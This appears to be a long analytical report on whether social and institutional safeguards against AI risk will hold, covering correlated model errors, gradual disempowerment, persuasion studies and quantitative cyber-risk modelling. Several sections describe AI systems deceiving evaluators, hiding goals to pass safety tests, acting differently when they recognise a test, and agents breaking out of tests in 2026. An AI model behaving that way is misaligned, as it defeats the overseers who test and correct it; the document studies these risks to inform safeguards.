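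A real case of this kind occurred on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, whose security software protects many large organisations, sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. The software was set up for 20 pieces of information, but the update made it look for a 21st, so it tried to read memory it should not have touched. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had crashed could not receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time.

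Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. That share was a poor guide to the harm, because many of the computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe, although CrowdStrike disputed their methods.

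CrowdStrike's customers could already limit such a failure by delaying new versions of its main program and watching what happened to others first. But the faulty file was one of the frequent small updates that went to everyone at once, because customers needed quick protection against new attacks. The company has since released these updates in stages and given customers more control over them. Delaying an update may help attackers, so each organisation has to weigh slower protection against the risk of a bad update.

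### When different AI systems make the same mistake

Organisations that buy from different AI companies may still share a weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend. Today's models are much more capable than those tested, so the overlap needs measuring again.

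Kim and colleagues also studied hiring, where the consequences are easiest to see. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each using software that wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none would notice a problem by checking its own figures.

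In finance, the main worry is that many AI systems will sell at the same moment. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of people. Each trader had some private information and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied on their own information more than people had, which should make bubbles less likely. But they could follow the crowd when the researchers told them to maximise profit and copying was profitable.

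This result is more reassuring about traders imitating one another than about traders relying on the same AI supplier. Ten copies of one model that read the same news may all decide to sell without observing one another. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji describe a related effect in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated trading programs never communicated, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. This happened partly because they had all mistakenly learned to be cautious.

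In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) look for such effects outside finance. They use scenarios for an electricity grid and for social welfare to argue that components which behave well on their own can still produce a bad result together. In the grid scenario, programs that trade electricity may herd and make prices swing. For example, if thousands of household batteries respond to the same low price by charging at once, they could cause a shortage. Operators can use such scenarios to decide what to test, but not to estimate how likely the problem is. The trading experiments have a similar limitation, because real firms add their own data, instructions and constraints to a model, which may make its behaviour more varied.

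### Checking an AI system before people depend on it

Suppose a city plans to use an AI system to find overpaid housing benefit and send bills to tenants. An assessor should check whether a tenant can dispute a bill before paying it. The tenant would need to see the data behind the bill, and the official who hears the case would need the power to cancel it. The city should also collect disputes in one place, because ten matching complaints are evidence of a fault that a tenant could not demonstrate alone.

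Few successful disputes may mean that the system is accurate or that tenants can't get the evidence they need. The city can find out which by having staff check a random sample of bills that nobody disputed. If they find errors in 5 per cent of these bills, the lack of disputes didn't mean that the bills were correct.

The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever can find the truth most cheaply. If the city can check a bill against its own records for £20 and a tenant would need a £2,000 expert, the city should do it. Requiring the city to prove every bill in advance would bring back the problem that led Parliament to repeal the old rule on computer evidence. A reasonable compromise is for the city to prove a bill once a tenant gives a specific reason to doubt it, and to collect no money on that bill until it has done so.

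The assessor should then ask who can pause the system, and what would make them do it. The city might agree to stop sending bills if the weekly number doubles, until somebody finds out why. It would lose little by pausing, since it can still collect a genuine debt a month later. If an AI system sends out ambulances, stopping it without a replacement could kill people, so human dispatchers have to take over during a pause. A pause may also not be enough if the system is tightly coupled to others. For example, if the city automatically passes unpaid bills to debt collectors, pausing billing will not recall the bills they already have, so the city also needs a way to withdraw those.

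Finally, people have to be able to work without the system. A backup that runs on the same AI model or cloud service may fail with it. The only convincing evidence that staff can manage is a rehearsal in which they do the work by hand and somebody measures how much they finish. If an office receives 1,000 cases a day and can handle 1,200 with AI but only 100 without it, a five-day outage leaves 4,500 cases waiting. After the system returns, the office needs more than 22 working days to clear them. Some tenants would by then have missed their rent, so staff need to know beforehand which cases to handle first.

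## Testing whether today's safeguards will last

An office whose staff can handle 100 cases a day by hand will lose that ability if it stops hiring people who know the work. Other safeguards can weaken in the same way, even if the rules describing them never change. An analyst who expects AI to become far more capable and widespread can test each safeguard by asking three questions. Does it react faster than the danger grows? Does it work only because somebody needs people? Is it independent of what it checks?

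### Speed, dependence and independence

The speed test compares a safeguard's response time with the time the danger takes to double. Suppose some harm from AI doubles every six months. It will grow by 12 per cent in the month a hospital takes to correct a fault, and eightfold in the 18 months a new law takes to come into force. The automatic pause in share trading passes this test easily. Britain's rule on computer evidence fails it, because it was still in force more than six years after the High Court accepted the sub-postmasters' main claims. Volunteers who maintain open-source software were failing it in 2026, when Anthropic reported flaws much faster than they could patch them.

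In the dependence test, analysts ask what would happen if an organisation could manage without the people who now restrain it. Researchers who object to a launch have some influence because their company would struggle to replace them. A terrorist who needs trained helpers runs the risk that one of them will go to the police. Both safeguards weaken if AI can do the work instead.

The independence test is whether a safeguard could fail together with the thing it checks. In the hospital example, the AI model wrote 100 dangerous drafts a month and a doctor caught 90 of them. Suppose the hospital replaces the doctor with a second AI model, which catches nine in ten of the errors that only the first model makes but none of the errors that both models make. If half the dangerous drafts come from shared errors, all 50 of those and 5 of the others will reach patients each month, a total of 55 instead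 of 10.

A repair that helps a safeguard pass one test can make it do worse on another. The second AI model reads a draft in a second, much faster than the doctor, but it is less independent. Many organisations will face this choice between speed and independence, because using more AI is the obvious way to keep up with AI that works quickly.

People have long disagreed about how soon safeguards will start to fail, and each of the three main positions emphasizes a different test.

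### The case that institutions will have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (a person's or company's decision to use a product). Adoption then spreads through society, which may require changes to companies, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in AI methods need not change society as quickly.

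Electricity followed this pattern. As O'Reilly recounts in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, factories gained little when they first replaced steam with electric power. The large gains came once owners realised they could send power to many small, specialised machines.

Concerns about safety slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example by estimating criminal risk. They found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Their best example of why caution makes sense is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't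 help detect cases that doctors have not yet noticed.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the core of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. For example, an AI that designed a drug overnight would still have to wait for trials and regulatory approval, however much it improved its own code. They expected people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more human work consisting of supervising AI.

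The best objection is that careful institutions don't set the pace of adoption. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts much faster progress, notes that while hospitals were hesitating over sepsis tools, doctors started using ChatGPT on their own. It cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group also thinks that most of the danger comes from adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own products. Change can also be fast without sudden jumps, and the group compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

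Narayanan's reply draws on software engineering, where AI adoption has been fastest. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, he says that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. By his rough estimate, writing code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and checking, delivering and taking responsibility for the result, and that work has expanded.

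This answer works well for the doctors, who still decide on the treatment after consulting a chatbot, but less well for AI companies, because a company that uses AI to build better AI does not need a hospital board's approval. Narayanan also concedes that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media. At that pace, even a transformation lasting thirty years would leave time for only two or three corrections.

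### A state that can do without its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with institutions' dependence on people than with speed. It argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society where it didn't apply.

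A state needs people first as taxpayers. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a general strike stops half of all work. The government loses 30 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts, so it has to negotiate. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on wages provide only 5 per cent of revenue, the same strike costs the government 2.5 per cent, and it can wait. The government also has less reason to pay for schools, because educated workers no longer produce much of its income.

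Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial historical parallel. Kulveit and colleagues note that these governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. They contrast them with South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and they regard this investment as a substantial reason why both later became democracies.

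A state also needs soldiers and police. A government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. That order might pass through hundreds of people, any of whom could object, whereas an order to autonomous weapons might pass through three or four. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts.

Finally, a state needs officials, who interpret rules as well as apply them. A benefits clerk can accept a late form from someone who was in hospital, and a judge can refuse to go along with an unlawful policy. Obedient AI systems in these jobs would not take bribes or build up power of their own, which is good for citizens, but they would not object on principle either. Rulers may find all of this attractive. Elections could continue, but the winners would need far fewer people to cooperate in order to ignore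 what voters wanted.

### How weakened institutions weaken one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let a healthy institution rescue a failing one, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence politicians and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing staff with AI could likewise promote laws and attitudes that would allow them to replace more staff.

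A remedy can also have side effects. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has long gone to workers, and their spending determines much of what companies produce. If workers lost most of that income to AI, the government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an allowance. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for income while the government would no longer depend on them for tax revenue.

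Culture has a similar problem. In the past, beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems could keep such beliefs in circulation even as the communities declined. A government could regulate what AI produces, but that would give it more control over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct power instead would leave the state more exposed to any harmful beliefs that had spread among them.

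Markets, the press and elections all depend on people's work and attention being valuable, so losing that value could make all three fail at once, which is known as a common-cause failure. An analyst should therefore not count them as three separate protections against this danger.

The strongest objection, from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people would still own the companies, land and computers even if nobody earned a wage. The income from AI would go to these owners, who could also decide what kind of culture to pay for. A few people would hold the power, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. The post's guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with capable AI to help.

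*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates both points. It notes that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so starting out with wealth doesn't guarantee keeping power. It also argues that a slow loss of influence may weaken the means people would use to respond, such as strikes and elections.

The critic seems to have the stronger argument in the first exchange, since a small group of owners with loyal and truthful AI advisers would have every reason to stay in control. But their staying in control would make little difference to most people's safeguards, because courts that answer to fifty owners will not protect a tenant from a wrong bill any better than courts that answer to nobody.

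*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in accounts of gradual disempowerment, which assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls before AI can replace officials and soldiers, the state will still need them. This is a good reason to watch how much governments and companies still need people, but it does not show when they will stop needing them.

### An AI that can pass its own inspection

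Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think both of these debates miss the main danger. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train. A system far more capable than people would probably have goals that nobody intended. It could behave well while it was weak, then act on those goals once it was confident of winning. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict the moves.

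Such a system could bypass institutions, for example by deceiving its evaluators, persuading or paying people to act for it, or finishing before a court or government could respond. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that humanity would get only one attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superhuman AI worldwide.

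The argument about deception is an extreme case of the independence test. Suppose a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of having dangerous goals, and a safe system passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time. If a dangerous system hides its goals badly and passes only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If it hides them well enough to pass as often as a safe system, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent, so the test is worthless even though its results look as good as ever.

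AI Futures Project draws an analogy with computer security. Ordinary precautions, such as good passwords, work because most attackers have limited resources and live under laws that they can't abolish. These precautions fail against a first-rate spy agency, and a hostile superintelligence would be worse. The group wants to avoid creating such an enemy, though it values methods of controlling weaker AI because they give people more time.

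Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI needs power to do harm, and that people decide how much power to give it. In a passage that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, they argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They regard deception as an engineering problem to solve during development and deployment.

The critics have two replies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that armed forces and businesses already use AI for consequential work, even though no one has solved the problem of deception. The second reply is that a long record of good conduct is weak evidence that a system is safe if it can tell which tasks matter. Both replies are sound, but the takeover argument still depends on an AI becoming capable enough to defeat every safeguard, and on this happening before people learn to detect hidden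 goals. No experiment has settled either point. If such a system did arrive, courts, insurers and complaints offices would offer almost no protection. Only safeguards that acted earlier, such as limits on what companies train, would help.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

Kapoor and Narayanan revisited their position in September 2026, after AI agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. They now think it plausible that AI agents will shift the balance in cybersecurity toward attackers,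 and that the evidence already justifies urgent action.

The first two concessions matter because Kapoor and Narayanan had argued a year earlier that the risks arise in deployment. A model that attacks another company during a test does harm before any customer, insurer or hospital has had a chance to refuse the model. The events of 2026 strongly support the critics on this point, as Kapoor and Narayanan largely acknowledge.

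They maintain that danger grows continuously and with warning signs. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is moderate evidence for their view, since a sudden takeover would have looked very different. But outsiders know only about the incidents that somebody found, and people find clumsy agents first. Warnings also help only if someone notices them and acts, and OpenAI's staff had missed several in the Hugging Face case.

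### Whether employers still need people

The result of the dependence test depends partly on jobs, and studies from 2026 disagree about how AI has affected them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total employment. Canada's statistics agency saw no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).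 Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes.

So far, these findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account best, because employers as a whole still need people. But the support is weak, because Kulveit and colleagues would expect much the same at this stage. Their paper includes a simplified projection in which wages first rise as automation advances, then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, a healthy job market is a poor guide to how close the collapse is.

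The figures for young people matter more for particular safeguards than for the economy as a whole. A law firm that hires few juniors this year will have few experienced lawyers in ten years who can spot a mistake in a contract written by AI. Its current partners can still spot such mistakes, and the firm's accounts won't show the problem coming. Kulveit and colleagues warn of this kind of loop, in which people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

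### How well AI persuades

Voters, officials and the staff who can stop a dangerous test are safeguards only if an AI cannot easily change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of a group that had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

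Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 12.9 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win £1,000. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the debaters improved only slightly, to 9.7 points.

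The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

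These results are strong evidence against any safeguard that relies on people being more persuasive than machines. They come close to refuting a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that people often give to charity willingly, so persuading them to donate is a mild test. The experiments did not test anything like persuading an official to risk their career by letting an AI out of a secure system.

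Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was doing so. After eight weeks it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. This is moderate evidence against the fear that everyday chatbots will quietly reshape what people believe. It is weaker evidence about a whole society that gets its news and company from AI for twenty years, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

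Another limit is that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to talk to it, as David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, observes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Campaigns will try to get round this limit because leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people (Chen, Kalla and Le, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

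Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them is a safeguard that works well at present. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which this warning reduced the chatbot's effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A plain label made little difference. But whoever runs the chatbot has to give the warning, and they may be the person trying to persuade, so the safeguard is weak on independence. Rules for a few large AI companies would not be enough either. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 people in which extra training made very small, widely available models as persuasive as the largest ones.

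### Models that the public does not see

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

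Anthropic's last point is central to the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents. *Lab vs. Life* traces much of their disagreement to whether progress happens inside a research laboratory or through repeated contact with real users. If a company keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one, customers, insurers and courts have nothing to react to. The public also gets no warning, because it sees only the weaker models. A safeguard that passes the speed test against released models may therefore fail it against unreleased ones.

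The report is therefore fairly strong evidence for the critics' view of where the danger could arise, but only weak evidence that a takeover is likely. Employees can be wrong about their own models, and "hard to control" could mean anything from ignoring instructions to plotting. The report also shows a safeguard working, since staff noticed the problem and argued about it. That safeguard would weaken if a company could do most of its research with AI, because it would have fewer employees who might worry and would lose less if they resigned.

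### Giving a safeguard an expiry condition

Analysts should count a safeguard that works now, even if it may fail later. For example, a doctor who catches nine errors in ten prevents harm this month, whichever of the three positions turns out to be right. But an analyst whose estimate relies on the doctor should state the condition under which the estimate stops being valid, and name something measurable that will change first. The table lists these conditions and early signs for some of the safeguards discussed so far.

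| Safeguard | Test it may fail | Expiry condition | Indicator to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reviews AI drafts | Dependence | Too few doctors can judge a case without AI | Share of deliberately planted errors that doctors catch |
| Volunteers fix software flaws | Speed | Reports arrive faster than fixes (already true of many projects) | Number of reported flaws without a patch |
| Novices lack the laboratory skill to make a biological weapon | Dependence | AI or automated equipment replaces hands-on practice | Repeated laboratory trials with the newest models |
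| Evaluators test a model before release | Independence | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Gap between results in obvious and disguised tests |
| Chatbots disclose that they aim to persuade | Independence | People get much of their political chat from operators who ignore the rule | Undercover checks of popular chatbots |
| Employees object to a dangerous launch | Dependence | The company can do its research without them | Share of research that AI completes without staff |
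| The state needs its citizens' cooperation | Dependence | Strikes and refusals no longer hinder it | Share of revenue from taxes on wages |

The indicator has to give enough warning for somebody to act. Suppose 10 dangerous drafts a month now reach the hospital's patients, the hospital can accept no more than 20, and hiring and training more doctors takes six months. If the number grows by 10 per cent a month, it will be 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, times as high by the time the new doctors start. The hospital must therefore begin hiring when the number reaches about 11 (20 ÷ 1.77), which is barely above today's level and before the problem is obvious.

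Somebody also has to be responsible for the response. The hospital could decide now that if doctors catch fewer than 85 per cent of planted errors for two months running, it will halve the number of drafts each doctor reads. Agreeing on this beforehand matters because later the hospital will depend more on the AI and have more to lose by slowing down. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. Safeguards that sacrifice more value should therefore come up for review sooner.

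For some safeguards, no indicator would warn of failure in time. If a model became good enough at deception to recognise disguised tests too, the gap in the fourth row would disappear, just as it would if the model had become safe. An analyst can still give a good test result some weight in a reversible decision, such as running a small trial that can be shut down. The result should carry much less weight in a decision to publish a model for anyone to download, or to let a model run the research that produces its successor.

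## Calculating the effect of social conditions and comparing interventions

A government that can pay for either faster software patches or more police has to estimate which would prevent more harm. It can compare them using a risk model, which is an explicit account of the steps from hazard to harm, with estimates of how likely and how harmful each step is. Some of the numbers in the model represent social conditions, so an analyst can change one and see how much the estimated total harm changes.

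### One AI model in three settings

Suppose that criminals attack companies in one region through known software flaws. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The expected loss in a year is

attempts × technical success × share of targets unpatched × chance of not containing the attack × loss per case.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year, each on a different company, and 40 per cent of the targets have not patched the flaw. If technical success, the chance that an attack works on an unpatched computer, is 5 per cent, criminals break into 20 companies. If responders fail to contain a quarter of these attacks before they do serious damage, and each failure costs $2 million, the yearly loss is $10 million.

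A new AI model then triples the number of attempts and doubles technical success. The last three rows of the table show possible outcomes.

| Situation | Attempts | Technical success | Unpatched | Not contained | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI model | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 25% | $10 million |
| With AI, same defences | 3,000 | 10% | 40% | 25% | $60 million |
| With AI, faster patching | 3,000 | 10% | 10% | 25% | $15 million |
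| With AI, responders overwhelmed | 3,000 | 10% | 40% | 50% | $120 million |

The same AI model leads to a loss of between $15 million and $120 million, depending on how well defenders cope. Testing the AI model could help to estimate technical success, but it would not show which row is closest to the truth. The analyst also needs patching records and evidence of how busy the response teams are. Open-source software was repaired slowly in 2026, which is a reason not to assume the third row. Even in that row, the loss is 50% higher than it was before the AI model, so good defences reduce the added danger but don't remove it.

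### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers have made calculations of this kind for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study that used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backward to its causes. Suppose a hospital loses its patient records if attackers get in and its backups also fail. In a given year, there is a 10 per cent chance that attackers get in with a stolen password and a 20 per cent chance that they get in through an unpatched flaw. If the two are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 10 + 20 − 2, or 28 per cent, where the 2 per cent is the chance of both, which the sum would otherwise count twice. If the backups fail a quarter of the time, the hospital has a 7 per cent chance of losing its records that year.

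An event tree starts with a single event, such as a break-in, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works, such as whether responders contain the attack and whether the backups work. Each path ends in an outcome with a probability and a loss. The formula for the yearly loss uses the worst path through such a tree and multiplies the result by the number of attempts.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show what influences what. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. For example, "staff shortage" might point to both "late patching" and "attack not contained". If the analyst learns that a company is patching late, the network raises the probability of a staff shortage, which in turn raises the probability that the company will fail to contain an attack.

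*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two leading proposals for applying these tools to AI. Both proposals' lead authors helped write the comparison, so it is not independent, but it discusses the proposals' weaknesses frankly.

### Estimating what AI adds to cybercrime

The first proposal, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It has six steps. In the first, analysts choose scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep those that are realistic, common in the past or likely to change with AI.

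They then divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Third, they estimate these numbers for a world without AI, using incident records and past cases. Fourth, they choose indicators of AI ability, which in practice are benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

In the fifth step, experts estimate how each number would change if a given task were the hardest one an AI model could solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values at random from these estimates and multiplies them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a range of possible losses, with a probability for each part of the range.

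Social conditions affect all four numbers in a scenario. Policing affects how many people become attackers and how often they attack, patching affects whether their attacks succeed, and working backups limit the damage. But the estimate accounts for these effects only if the historical data or the experts' answers reflect them. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

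*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to espionage by the most capable states. Nine security experts made the estimates for one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

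In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected yearly loss. Losses from phishing rose most, because AI could already write personal messages and gather information about victims. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. AI models have improved so much since then that these higher estimates are probably the better guide to late 2026.

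In some scenarios, AI caused the increase mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging. A government therefore cannot assume that one kind of measure, such as making attacks harder to carry out, will work best in every scenario.

The estimated loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The imaginary experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the pre-AI data. This removed some of the rare, very expensive cases and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact of the method.

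In the scenario that both humans and the AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these differences, and in some comparisons the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's. The other eight results could therefore be far too low. The human experts were not fully reliable either, since one apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave a number a third as large.

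Murray and colleagues also left out how defenders might react, because they reasoned that attackers adopt AI faster. They assumed that attackers could get round any safeguards in the AI model, reasoning that determined users can still defeat those of leading models. In terms of the invented example, their study compares the first row of the table with the second and cannot show whether the third or the fourth will follow. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but think the comparisons can help set priorities.

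### Giving defences their own place in the calculation

The second proposal, from the University of California, Berkeley, addresses a different decision, namely whether a danger has become intolerable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that AI companies' capability thresholds are mostly yes-or-no limits with vague wording, such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. They propose a Bayesian network that would instead estimate the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and update it as evidence arrives.

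Their sample threshold is met when AI changes how attackers work and either outpaces cyber defence or transforms the threat very quickly. They measure defence by how easily organisations can prevent attacks and recover from them. These social conditions have their own nodes and evidence, so the same AI ability can be rated manageable in one country and intolerable in another.

Their case study is phishing. The nodes would cover how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their victims, how much of the work they automate, how many messages they send and how well countermeasures work. In one study they cite, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written. Messages from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12 per cent. A click may not lead to a loss, because the victim's company may block the fake site or the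 bank may reverse the payment. An analyst can add a node for each.

An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. This period begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so we cannot tell from the counts alone how much of the growth AI caused.

The network's main drawback is the number of estimates it needs. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs them for 1,024. Many of these combinations have no data, so experts would have to guess. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small networks that answer narrow questions.

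The SaferAI method is more convenient for spending decisions because it estimates the loss in dollars from a particular kind of attack. The Berkeley network is better for assessing whether defences are keeping up. An analyst can also combine them, since the cyber study already stores each scenario as a simple Bayesian network, and the analyst could add a node for the defenders' response without starting again.

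### Why feedback loops are hard to include

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop. The computer needs the probabilities of a node's causes before it can calculate the node, so no node in a loop could be calculated first. But social conditions often form loops. For instance, successful attacks exhaust the people who respond to them, which makes the next attacks more likely to succeed.

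The invented example can show how much a loop matters. Suppose response teams can handle 80 break-ins a year. They fail to contain a quarter of those 80 and every break-in beyond them. The AI model leads to 120 break-ins, so 20 of the first 80 and all of the remaining 40 do serious damage. That is 60 out of 120, which gives the 50 per cent failure rate in the last row of the table.

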